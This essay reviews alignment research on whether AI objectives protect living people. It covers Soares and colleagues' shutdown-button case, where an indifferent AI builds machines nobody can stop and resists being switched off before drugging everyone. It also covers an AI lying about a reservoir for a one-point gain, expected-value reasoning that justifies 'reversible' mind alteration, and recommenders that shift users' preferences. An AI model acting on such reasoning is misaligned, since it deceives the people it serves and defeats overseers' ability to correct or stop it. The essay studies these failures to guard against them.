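Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general version of the last step. In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so lowering any attribute makes room to raise another, and each attribute has a minimum value. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state.

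Once the robot has finished optimizing, every attribute its goal leaves out will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the goal mentions, and score higher.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with 5 of each. If the designer tells the system only about revenue and engagement, and no quantity can fall below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. Well-being falls to zero even though nothing in the system's objective counts against it, because the system uses the resources for revenue and engagement instead.

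The theorem depends on that trade-off. Its model assumes that all attributes compete, but people's true beliefs often don't interfere with a plan and sometimes help it, as with the bridge's engineers. An indifferent AI has no reason to lie when honesty doesn't hinder its plan. The theorem therefore supports only the limited conclusion that anything in living people's lives is at risk to the extent that it competes with the goal.

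Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report Neth's criticism that the model is too narrow because an objective might mention everything people care about in a simplified form. They examine such objectives, and also a simpler case in which the AI values most states of the world correctly and gets a few wrong. In their example of the simpler case, two trains approach a junction. People value both trains going straight at 0.9, one train turning at 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which turns, and a crash at 0. An AI might agree about the first three outcomes but value the crash at 1. If it optimises hard enough, it will cause the crash.

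Cross and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible states and people regard none as perfect, an error about a single state can be this bad. They do not show how likely training is to produce such an error. The result means that a goal that mentions living people may still fail to protect them if it describes them incorrectly.

The small gain is also decisive only if the AI always takes the highest-scoring option. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that optimise less hard, such as *quantilizers*, which pick from the top fraction of available actions. A quantilizer running the water supply might well choose the honest plan at 100 over the dishonest one at 101, but only by luck, since honesty adds nothing to a plan's score.

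### Autonomy and survival

The argument also applies to things other than beliefs, such as autonomy, which is people's ability to make decisions about their own lives and have those decisions take effect. The residents might know all about the flooded valley and vote against the reservoir. An AI with the same goal would then have reason to build it anyway, or to make sure the vote has no force, without having to change anyone's mind. This is because the goal awards a point for overruling the residents and gives no value to their having a say.

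The same argument applies to survival. Neither a snapshot goal nor a counterfactual goal depends on anyone staying alive. If the person who wrote the hour-old slip dies, the slip still specifies the same reward. Living people also take up land and energy that the AI could put to other uses.

In the online discussion *But why would the AI kill us?*, which concerns AI takeover in general, one commenter guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing living people. A maximiser that was exactly indifferent to people would kill them even for that gain, provided that killing them used fewer resources than it gained.

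A good objection in the discussion is that, with gains this small, even tiny preferences about humans, for or against, would outweigh the resources. So the argument about survival applies only to goals that give living people almost exactly no weight. Suppose a goal gave each aspect of their welfare a weight of one part in a million. That is a thousand times larger than a gain of one part in a billion, so the AI would let people live. But it would not stop the AI from lying about the reservoir, which gains one part in a hundred. Very weak concern for living people could keep them alive but not informed or in charge.

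The same discussion mentions two dangers to living people besides the gain from extra resources. Killing people might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win a conflict with them, and very fast development could wreck the human habitat and kill many people incidentally.

### Pushing someone into a river

Farquhar and colleagues built a small test in which a person is physically in the way. An agent is trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. It has three possible actions, whose effects depend on where the person is:

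| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person goes into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person into the river, takes the short path and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective that treats the person's position as delicate scores every plan as though the person stayed on the path. Under that assumption, the short path never opens and barging gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path, which earns 1.

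Farquhar and colleagues also scored both agents with a penalty of 11 for barging that neither agent's objective included. The ordinary agent's score fell to −1, while the path-specific agent still scored 1.

They then gave the path-specific agent a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step. Sometimes it knocked the person into the river by accident. It then took the short path deliberately, because the person's position was now "river" and the score treated that position as fixed. The agent's average reward rose to 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty for barging. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, since the agent adapts to circumstances it had no reason to bring about.

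The example has no action for pulling the person out of the water, but one is easy to add. The path-specific agent would gain nothing from a rescue, because its score treats the person as being in the river whether or not the agent helps. It would get its ice cream instead. This would remain true even if the designers added a reward of 50 for the person being on dry land, whereas an ordinary agent with that reward would pull the person out.

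A snapshot goal is less strict than the path-specific objective because its content could include a reward for saving a drowning person. An AI with a snapshot goal walks past only if that content gives it no reason to stop. With the path-specific objective, designers who keep the agent from using the person's position as a means can no longer reward it for improving that position.

### What a live goal protects

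A live goal that depends on approval requires somebody to approve, so it gives the AI a reason to keep people in existence and deal with their complaints. A snapshot goal doesn't provide that reason by itself. How well the live goal protects people depends on how many points the AI would lose by manipulating them. If it lost 25 points by wearing down the residents' expectations, it would end up with 95 by doing so and 100 by supplying them without changing their expectations, so it would supply them. The AI with the snapshot goal would also leave the residents alone if it lost more by misleading them than the one point it gains, but it would still have no reason to listen to them.

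A live goal gives the AI no reason to keep people as they are. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) imagine an AI that must maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. Its programmers expect to correct any alarming behaviour by expressing their dissatisfaction. But the AI can meet its goal by drugging people, who would still be alive and would approve. It therefore has reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and to resist anyone who tries to turn it off before it has finished drugging everyone.

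Even the AI's reason to keep people alive depends on how the goal combines their approval. If the goal averages approval, the AI can raise the average by getting rid of people who disapprove. If it adds approval up, the AI might get a higher total from a larger number of people who are easier to please.

A live goal is still likely to be safer for people's survival than a snapshot goal that ignores the living. But it is probably more dangerous for their minds, at least when the AI is good at persuasion, because the AI gains 20 points by changing what people want, apart from any other use it has for the change.

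### Indifference as a method

The same gap appears in other designs that make an AI safer by making it indifferent to something. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the slightest sign that it is turning against humanity. A capable AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong's remedy adjusts the AI's utility so that it values its destruction as highly as success, which leaves it no reason to interfere with the detonator. The AI may still turn against humanity, but will most likely do so without disarming the explosives first.

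*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) reviews several methods of this kind. Some make an agent's reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to influence the event. Others make the agent act as if the event could never happen, or switch it from one reward to another without the agent resisting or seeking the switch. Designers can apply these methods to a reward function too complicated for them to understand, and to an agent far more capable than they are, because the methods only cancel particular reasons for acting. Designers don't have to work out what the agent ought to care about, and the methods don't make the agent care about it.

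The running example is a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. The robot earns 1 for each drink. It loses 1 if it asks someone for identification, or if a human check finds that it wrongly gave out or withheld a wristband. Humans check only 1% of customers. The robot's best policy is to give everyone a wristband and then sell a drink to everyone still wearing one.

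One of the fixes is a small counterfactual goal, in which the reward for drinks depends on whether the customer *would* have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for identification. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. But it judges by appearance, because the penalty for asking for identification is larger than the gain. Appearance is right two times in three, so on these numbers about a third of the people it serves are under 18. The fix removes the robot's reason to hand out false wristbands but doesn't correct the designers' mistake about the penalty for checking.

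Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude by hoping for research that goes beyond indifference to *corrigibility*, where an agent actively helps people to correct it. Soares and colleagues had already shown how far apart these two things are. They studied an AI with an off-switch and two utility functions, $U_N$ for normal operation and $U_S$ for shutting down properly. To make the AI indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, they gave it a compensation, $f$, if somebody does:

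$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\, a_1]$$

Here $a_1$ is whatever the AI does before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. The compensation adjusts the AI's utility after a shutdown to equal what it would expect without one, so the AI gains nothing by protecting the button or by pressing it.

Now the AI has to write the software for some heavy construction machinery. If the machines ignore shutdown commands, the AI expects 101 from normal operation and −1,000 if somebody presses the button. If the machines obey, it expects 100 from normal operation and 0 after a shutdown. But when somebody presses the button, the compensation adds 1,101 for disobedient machines and 100 for obedient ones. The AI therefore gets 101 from disobedient machines and 100 from obedient ones whether or not anyone presses the button, so it builds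 machines that nobody can stop. The compensation that makes it indifferent to a button press also removes its reason to make the button work. Soares and colleagues prove that the AI makes this choice however small the gain in normal operation and however large the loss at shutdown.

For this reason, Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists wanting to preserve the button as a separate requirement from not trying to press it and not trying to stop others from pressing it.

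The compensation also creates new reasons to interfere. Suppose a coin toss will give the AI 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If the AI builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The compensation then makes a pressed button worth 10 too, so the AI expects 10 instead of 5. Soares and colleagues warn that an AI like this could also have reason to modify its programmers if they tended to shut it down just when things were going well by its standards.

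*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) explains that a later version, causal indifference, repairs part of the problem. The AI plans both for the case where the shutdown command comes and for the case where it doesn't, while ignoring its own influence on which one occurs. Its score now includes how well it would shut down, so it has reason to build machines that stop on command. But the AI still has no reason to make sure that the person at the button knows enough to decide whether to press it.

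## Would the defining people's own values protect the living?

The person at the button is unprotected because nobody put any concern for her into the AI's goal. But real people care what happens to themselves next year and to their children after that, and most hate being lied to. If the AI's goal consists of what such people value, deceiving the living lowers the AI's score, even without a clause about deception.

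This reply applies to goals like the one in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, where the utility of a possible world is how good a certain person would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". On the natural reading, a world includes its whole history, so the judge considers how people came to be content as well as how content they are.

The AI that manages a region's water can gain one point by lying about the flooded valley. If last year's residents, on reflection, would have taken 30 points off any world in which somebody deceived their later selves, the lie yields 101 − 30 = 71 points and honesty still yields 100, so the AI tells the truth.

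A goal defined by the residents' values last year protects them better in one respect than a goal that follows their current values, because the AI can't get rid of an objection they held last year by manipulating them until they drop it.

Proponents of these designs rely on the defining people's values to protect the living, and some say so explicitly. Yudkowsky writes that extrapolated volition takes into account the wishes of the billions now alive, including "our wish to live, and our wish for freedom". He also suggests that preventing something should require less agreement than causing it, which would make it fairly easy to act on a widespread dislike of being deceived. Later in the same essay, though, he says instead that humanity might adopt this rule afterwards, because it could make a flawed starting design harder to replace. Christiano's claim that his goal does not obviously lead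 to terrible consequences also depends on the defining person's values. His definition doesn't mention the living, so the hypothetical person has to care about them.

Leake addresses this most explicitly, in a dialogue explaining QACI. One character objects that the AI would lock in its user's values. The others answer that a reasonable user would ask for everyone to be able to reflect on their own values and choose which ones to endorse, not for everyone to be forced to watch the most popular television show of 2023. The AI would then lock in the user's wish that people stay free to change their minds. This is a good answer, but it assumes that the user is reasonable and that the AI captures what the user meant.

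### Capturing enough of what people value

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences fail to capture the "thick" content of human values, meaning concepts such as cruelty or dignity that both describe and evaluate. It notes that the usual methods of training AI on human feedback assume that a reward or utility function models people's preferences well. A function fitted to people's choices between films or meals may predict their tastes accurately but miss their objection to being tricked, because none of those choices involved a trick.

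Yudkowsky makes a similar point by treating human motivation as a sum of drives, $U_1(x)$ to $U_{245}(x)$. If designers transfer only the first ten to an AI, it will disregard the other 235. His example is an AI that sacrifices people's liberty to keep them from harm. If the objection to manipulation is the eleventh drive, the first ten won't make up for its absence.

Even a value that designers capture may fail in circumstances its holders never imagined. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer writes fictional memoirs by humans who serve ants. In one, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land and drop them next to colonies to spear them. Some of the anteaters eat many ants first. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain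 it to them afterwards, because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is.

The concept of manipulation could fail in the same way. People recorded today object to lies, threats and drugging, and can say roughly what is wrong with each. A far more capable AI might steer people without doing any of these. Whether the recorded objection covers this depends on how the AI extends the concept to cases those people never considered. In another of Conitzer's memoirs, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has to make this kind of judgement. After some controversy, it concludes that certain ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer isn't sure there is a fact about what ants would want in such matters.

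*The formal goal is a pointer*, a post defending QACI, answers that designers don't have to describe human values, because a sufficiently advanced AI will come to understand them whatever its goal is. The designers only need to refer to them unambiguously. This solves the problem of omissions from a list, since a reference to everything a person would value on reflection includes the eleventh drive. But it doesn't help if the reference is faulty. The post describes a hypothetical AI that notices its designers tried and failed to point to their values, and then maximises whatever they pointed to instead.

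A reference may also correctly pick out somebody whose values are bad. One commenter on the post mentions Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency exchange founder convicted of fraud, who may have had the wrong values, or the right values and poor judgement. The post's author is 60% confident that nearly everyone would arrive at much the same values with enough rationality and a good enough decision theory. The author would therefore be fairly comfortable with an AI that maximised Bankman-Fried's extrapolated volition. The commenter would not be comfortable even with an AI that maximised their own, because somebody given control of the universe may not keep the values they had in a normal society.

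The commenter's worry applies especially to manipulation. People learn to respect each other's judgement partly because other people can answer back. Christiano's emulated person starts out alone with an unlimited computer, so nobody is there to answer back.

### People outside the base

Once a snapshot goal is 150 years old, everyone alive will have been born after the snapshot. They will depend entirely on how much the defining people cared about their descendants and what they wanted for them.

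An Arbital argument about animals gives some grounds for optimism. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small minority that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. People born later ought to be even safer, since most defining people care about at least some of them.

But a small minority can also have terrible wishes, and how much harm it does depends on how the procedure combines everyone's values. In a note added to the same page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg to one proposed procedure, in which representatives of different values bargain. If they fail to agree, a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator. Suppose that 1% of participants sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a heaven is good. Even if all the others would create a heaven, an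 ordinary participant values the lottery at

$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$$

This is worse than getting nothing, so the other 99% would hand over the entire future in exchange for a promise of no hell. People born later would have to live with the result without having been represented in the bargaining.

Infants are a difficult case even when they are among the defining people. Yudkowsky points out that the expectation that a baby will grow into an ordinary human is in its parents and its genes, not in its mind at six months. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's own wishes might therefore turn it into something very strange. He would rely on the adults' wishes, so the baby's future ability to judge for itself would depend on what other people value.

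The defining people may also come to care about a different group from the one the designers had in mind. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, one commenter supposes that people's considered values are largely selfish. The emulated people in Christiano's scheme would then direct the AI to benefit themselves instead of the biological humans outside. Another commenter expects simulated people to outnumber real ones, so an AI that gave them equal weight might neglect the real ones. Christiano remarked that his views on the moral importance of people in hypotheticals would change if he discovered he was in one. A person who loved her neighbours when her brain was scanned might feel differently about them after a thousand subjective years among emulations.

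### Keeping people or replacing them

Suppose a defining person wants his daughter to be alive and happy in thirty years. An AI could look after her, or it could let her die and later build someone with her memories and character. The replacement would satisfy the goal if the captured wish is about anyone who fits the daughter's description, but not if it is about her in particular.

*epistle to the successor*, a letter to a future AI, treats the question largely as a practical one. It grants that an AI could eliminate humanity's ecosystem and potentially resurrect it later, but suggests that this might take more resources than preserving it, and that resurrected humans would be much less inclined to trust the AI. Neither consideration would matter to an AI that could rebuild people with few resources and didn't need their trust.

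An AI with a snapshot goal has reason to keep detailed records of the defining people, because the records are evidence of what its goal is. It would therefore be well placed to rebuild those people, but only as they were at the time of the snapshot. If it restored a woman from last year's recording, she would lose the year since, including any changes of mind. The recorded woman's wish to go on living might count as satisfied, even though the present woman would be gone.

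Philosophers disagree about how much would be lost. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a machine that destroys a traveller's body on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. He argues that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, whatever causes it, so travelling this way is about as good as ordinary survival. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), G. A. Cohen argues that people have reason to cherish particular existing things of value, and not to swap them for something slightly better.

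Most parents would presumably side with Cohen about their own children. But the AI's goal may depend on what the defining people would think after reflecting for a very long time. If Parfit's argument persuaded them, the AI would have less reason to keep the people who happen to be alive, especially if it could keep its records up to date.

### Welfare without authority

Captured values might also include people's welfare but not their authority over their own lives. Yudkowsky's example is *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people from danger and distress but disregard their liberty. An AI that cared only about welfare would have reason to lie whenever the truth would upset people without helping them.

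Yudkowsky thinks that, between humans, the living person should have the final say. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky doesn't hold an AI to the same rule, because it might not share two human faults. Humans are bad at working out what someone else would want on reflection, and they are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for those people's own good. He also thinks that giving Fred a genie that would warn him about a fatal wish and then grant it is not much better than murdering him.

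Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI could overrule the living Fred if a wiser Fred would have approved. Yudkowsky guesses that most people's extrapolated wishes may allow people to sometimes affect one another without consent. So if the wiser Fred's judgement counts as Fred's own, an AI could manipulate the living Fred into agreeing without violating its goal.

Some people don't want others, or even themselves, to think independently. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* suggests that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they play, and that many may be in games that make them want to keep their current views and avoid further reflection. Many loving parents might ask an AI to shield their children from doubt about the parents' religion, though Leake's reasonable user would not.

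Yudkowsky imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000, and supposes that even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. A snapshot of their values would have included real love for future generations and a strong wish to stop some of them from marrying the people they loved. He relies on extrapolation to keep the love and remove the wish, which requires the procedure to depart a long way from what people actually thought.

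### Acting before the answer is known

In practice, the AI may have to act while it is still working out what values to follow. Orthogonal, the research organisation where Leake works, wants a goal that is "eventually aligned", meaning safe from a certain point onwards rather than up to a certain point. The designers must then make sure the system has passed that point before they launch it.

Leake acknowledges that without precautions, her AI would take over the world and kill everyone to get more computing power if it could. Its task is to solve a mathematical problem, and it isn't told to care about the world. Her design therefore confines the AI so that the action it outputs is its only meaningful influence on the world. Participants in the discussion of Christiano's proposal coined the term "eventually-Friendly AI" for a system that has the right goal but has not yet worked out what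 that goal implies. One of them thought such a system might begin by destroying the human world, since it would have nothing to guide it until it finished its calculation.

In a passage quoted in *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano argues that if the AI can reason as well as people can, it will avoid anything that people suspect would be bad according to its goal, such as torture. One commenter tested this by supposing that the designers give the AI only a cryptographic hash of the brain scan, a short code from which it can't practically recover the data. People could still say that the goal probably counts against torture, but the AI couldn't work this out from the definition. Christiano's side replied that the AI could ask people, or use their understanding of one another. The commenter doubted that an AI without a usable model of a human could do either.

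That 2012 exchange was about an AI that starts from a formula. An AI trained on human writing starts with plenty of evidence that people mind being tortured and lied to. But incomplete knowledge of people's values would protect the living only in part.

Suppose the AI assigns probability $p$ to the possibility that the finished values put a worth $W$ on leaving living minds unaltered, and otherwise expects them to put no worth on it. Altering those minds would bring a gain $g$. If the AI has to decide now, it forgoes the gain when

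$$pW > g$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $W = 1000$, the left side is 100, so the AI forgoes a gain of 50 but takes a gain of 150. If it understood people better and set $p$ at 0.99, it would forgo any gain below 990. A well-informed AI should therefore avoid obvious deception from the start. It would be less certain about kinds of influence that the defining people had never come across.

This comparison favors the gain. Extra energy or computing power is useful whatever the finished values turn out to be, so the AI can count nearly all of it, while it has to multiply $W$ by $p$. Leake's utilities also run from 0 to 1, so $W$ can't be more than 1, and with $p = 0.1$ any gain above 0.1 outweighs $pW$.

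If the AI can postpone the decision until it knows the answer, uncertainty may protect people better. Suppose waiting reduces the gain from 150 to 140. Altering people's minds now is worth 150 − 0.1 × 1000 = 50 on average. If the AI waits, it has a 90% chance of learning that the finished values don't count against the alteration and gaining 140. Otherwise it leaves people alone. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 140 = 126, so the AI waits. Yudkowsky would go further and have a young AI stop whenever humanity's extrapolated wishes are too chaotic to follow. It would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

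The argument for waiting weakens if the AI thinks it can undo the harm. Suppose it expects to be able to restore people's minds, which reduces the loss from 1,000 to 200 if the finished values count against the alteration. The 200 covers the time people spend deceived and the effort of restoring their minds. Acting now is then worth 150 − 0.1 × 200 = 130, which is more than the 126 from waiting, so the AI alters people's minds immediately and plans to restore them if necessary. Yet if it had known that the finished values counted against the alteration, it would have left people alone, because a loss of 200 is greater than a gain of 150. If it can't wait, it now alters people's minds even for the gain of 50, since the expected loss is only 0.1 × 200 = 20.

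Manipulation is especially easy to justify this way because false beliefs look easy to correct, but people act on them in the meantime. A resident who hears the truth about the valley a year late may already have turned down a good offer for her house and fallen out with the neighbours who tried to warn her. If the AI believes it can rebuild people from records, it may even count killing them as reversible. That judgment depends on its own estimate of how well a restoration would work, and it hasn't finished computing the values that would determine what counts as a successful one.

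### When the living disagree with their own snapshots

Suppose the designers recorded a woman's mind last year, when she was determined never to sell her family's farm. She has since thought it over, without interference from the AI, and now wants to sell. If the snapshot goal includes her old wish, the AI has reason to stop her, and the easiest way may be to mislead her about what the farm is worth. Her own past values would then give the AI a reason to manipulate her.

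In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit discusses whether people have reason to fulfil desires they no longer have. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. For example, someone who wants to go swimming this evening usually wants to only if she still feels like it then. Other desires have no such condition, such as the wish to be a poet in the example on which Derek's story is based. Parfit expects most people to doubt that a man has a strong reason to write poems merely because he once wanted to for so long.

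If a snapshot captured these conditions, people could still change their tastes freely. They would have less freedom to change their ideals, because people often want to live by their ideals even if they stop believing in them. Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who expects to inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He signs a document that will transfer the land and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to when he is older. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she could reasonably feel bound by her promise to the young man and believe that the older man can't release her from it. An AI with a snapshot goal would be in the same position for every unconditional wish in the snapshot.

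A real version of this problem arises in medical ethics with advance directives, in which people say how doctors should treat them if they lose the ability to decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He imagines that before her illness she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease. Dworkin argues that her doctors should respect it, even though she now enjoys her life, because of a right he calls *precedent autonomy*. He thinks people have an interest in living as they believe they should, as well as in having pleasant experiences, and that Margo can no longer form or revise a view of how her life should go.

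Rebecca Dresser, in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), objects that doctors would be letting a contented patient die for the sake of an earlier opinion. Healthy people often know too little about dementia to decide well about it. Many also take life one day at a time and don't see it as a story that needs a fitting end. She would let the state limit such directives to protect the patient as she is now.

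In the farm case, both would side with the living woman. Dworkin gives Margo's earlier decision authority because she can't make a new one to replace it, but the farm's owner is able to make a new decision and has done so. A snapshot goal that held the owner to her old wish would give her past wishes more authority than even Dworkin would.

However, an AI might deny that she is competent. Any living person is poorly equipped to decide compared with a version of herself who knew everything the AI knows and could think as fast as it does. An AI that used this standard could treat every living person who disagreed with their snapshot as Dworkin treats Margo.

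Sensible defining people would probably want their later selves to have the final say, and if the AI captured that wish, the farm's owner could sell. But the AI would have to capture it precisely. If the recorded value is "give my later self whatever she then wants", the AI can once again score better by changing what she wants, even though the definition itself is still uninfluenceable. People presumably mean that the AI should respect changes of mind that come about in an acceptable way, so it also needs to know which ways they would accept.

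The reply from rich values therefore shows that snapshot and counterfactual goals need not neglect the living. The protection comes from the goal's content rather than its definition, so it works only as far as the AI has captured that content correctly. If the AI has got it wrong, the living can't correct the mistake by changing their own minds.

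## Can the AI change living minds without any reason to?

When the AI lied about the reservoir, it gained a point. An AI can also change people when the change gains it nothing.

Suppose the AI that manages the region's water never lies, and supplies water so reliably that the residents stop paying attention to it. After ten years, nobody attends the public meetings, and few residents could judge a plan for a new reservoir. The AI scores the same as it would have with well-informed residents, so it had no reason to make them ignorant and would do nothing to keep them that way. Their ignorance is a *side effect*, a change that the AI causes without having any reason to.

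Designs that stop changes in people's minds from affecting the AI's score don't prevent this kind of influence. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) proposed an early version of the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks, and conceded that designers can't do much to stop the posts themselves from affecting opinions.

### Delicate and stable

Whether this matters depends on what people's minds are like. Farquhar and colleagues call parts of the world like minds *delicate*, meaning that they are easy to harm deliberately and that a good reward for them is hard to specify. A reward for political beliefs is hard to specify because there may be no defensible way to rank them, or because it may be unethical to write a ranking into a machine. In other cases a ranking exists, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it. Sometimes the law forbids the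 reward, because an AI that deliberately moved the price of an asset might be committing market manipulation.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired and objects. Her case is formally identical to that of Bob, who hated conspiracy theories until exposure to them converted him. Many people would side with Diana after she exercises and with Bob before his conversion. But an objective based only on the structure of the problem and the ratings has to treat both cases alike.

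The designers can avoid the question by giving the AI no incentive to control the delicate state. For this to keep people safe, their minds must also be *stable*, meaning that influence that isn't aimed at them is unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues compare a delicate but stable system to a puzzle box. The box opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots, but it stays shut when someone who doesn't know the trick fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

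They draw a similar comparison with computer security. Some websites make users type a phrase such as "delete my repo" before erasing a project. This prevents accidents but doesn't stop an intruder, who can type the phrase too. Removing an AI's incentive has the opposite effect. It guards against deliberate harm, but people stay safe only if something else already prevents accidents.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves while influences push them in many directions, and because these beliefs already withstand competing campaigns. This is plausible for a person who hears from many sources, but less so if one AI writes or selects most of what the person reads, since the influences may then all push the same way.

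Stability is also hard to establish, because however many ordinary behaviours turn out to be harmless, a single one with a bad result would show that the system is unstable. If somebody could manipulate a thing deliberately, some sequence of actions will change it, and an AI might arrive at that sequence while pursuing something else. The puzzle box stays shut when used as a mallet because hammering is nothing like solving it. But an AI that optimises hard repeats whatever works, and this may happen to be what opens the box. Farquhar and colleagues describe a user who would be radicalised by the content that is most interesting to them by their present views. A recommender that ignores every future change in opinion would still choose that content.

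### Cats, pandas and a simulated recommender

Removing the incentive can still do a lot of good. In a discussion of the click-prediction design, Koen Holtman described a system that picks five posts to suggest one after another, aiming to get as many clicks as possible. Each time, the user either clicks the link or leaves the site. A link to a post about cats has a 50% chance of a click. A first link to a post about pandas has only a 40% chance, but anyone who reads it becomes so keen on pandas that they are certain to click on all the other panda links.

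With five panda posts the expected number of clicks is 5 × 0.4 = 2. With five cat posts it is

$$0.5 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^3 + 0.5^4 + 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$$

An ordinary system therefore shows pandas and changes the user's opinion. A system that scores every post by the user's original opinions gives each panda link a 40% chance of being clicked, so it predicts only about 0.66 clicks from the panda posts and shows cats. It gets about one fewer click per user than the ordinary system, because the panda posts were worth showing only for the change they caused.

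Holtman also pointed out that this stops working when all the posts the system can choose from change people's opinions. The user's opinions will then change however the system chooses, and if the posts are particularly stupid and viral, the change may reinforce itself.

Farquhar and colleagues tested their path-specific objectives in an early simulation of a recommender, which they adapted from work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. The simulation had 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and each run lasted 2,000 steps. At every step, small neural networks recommended articles to a sample of users and received a reward of 1 for each click. Users who clicked became more loyal, so they appeared more often in later samples. Users also became slightly more interested in the type of article the system showed them. Every 10 steps, the simulation replaced the worst-scoring networks with copies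 of the best.

The copying rewards influence, because a network whose users have developed more predictable tastes gets more clicks, and the simulation copies networks that get more clicks. The path-specific versions changed the score used to choose which networks to copy. One version calculated the score as though users still had their starting preferences, another as though they had the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations, and the last as though each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at every step. The designers treated loyalty differently from preferences, because they saw nothing wrong with a system that wins loyal users by serving them well.

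Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningful loss of accuracy. The version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the other two. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended. The extra calculation added less than 15% to the training time.

But preferences kept drifting under every version, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, because users in the simulation always become more interested in what they see. A more accurate recommender shows each user the same few topics more often, so it changes the user's interests faster. Suppose each showing adds 0.003 to a user's interest in a topic. Showing one favourite topic 100 times adds 0.3 to the user's interest in it, while spreading 100 articles evenly over ten topics adds only 0.03 for each topic.

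This also explains an odd result with an older remedy, which moves the recommenders to different groups of users at every step so that none benefits from the users it has shaped. The remedy seemed to reduce drift at first because it slowed learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift ended up larger.

The simulation can't measure how much real recommenders change people, because Farquhar and colleagues built the drift into the simulated users. It does separate two causes of drift that are hard to tell apart in practice. Selection for influence caused some of it, and the path-specific score reduced that part. The rest came from the recommender doing its job well for users whose tastes are unstable. Farquhar and colleagues had scored the outcome for the person in the river, but they couldn't do the same for the users because they didn't know what a desirable change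 in preferences would look like.

### The expensive mace

In the panda example, the panda posts were worth showing only because they changed the person's opinion. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman showed in 2021 that the method can fail when something else in the person's mind changes along with the opinion.

One example is a mobile game that sells weapons. The AI chooses an opponent for each new player and tries to maximise what the player then spends. A known trick is to match the player against someone more skilled who carries an expensive weapon. The player loses, concludes that the opponent won because of the weapon, and buys it. To remove the AI's reason to do this, the designers score it on what the player *would* buy if the player's original ranking of the weapons had not changed, everything else being equal.

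In the first version of the example, the player can buy a plain longsword or a much more expensive, flashier sword with lightning and sound effects. The player initially knows that the two are equally good. Losing to an opponent with either sword teaches the player that swords are useful, but losing to the flashy one also makes the player overrate it. When the AI restores the player's original ranking, it predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword whichever opponent they lost to. The AI then no longer has a reason to choose the opponent with the flashy sword, but nothing stops it from doing so.

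If the new weapon is an equally flashy mace instead of a sword, it is still no better than the longsword, but players have to use it differently. Someone who loses to a mace starts to learn how to fight with one, so the match changes the player's knowledge of the game as well as the ranking. The designers told the AI to reset the ranking, and players' knowledge counts as part of "everything else".

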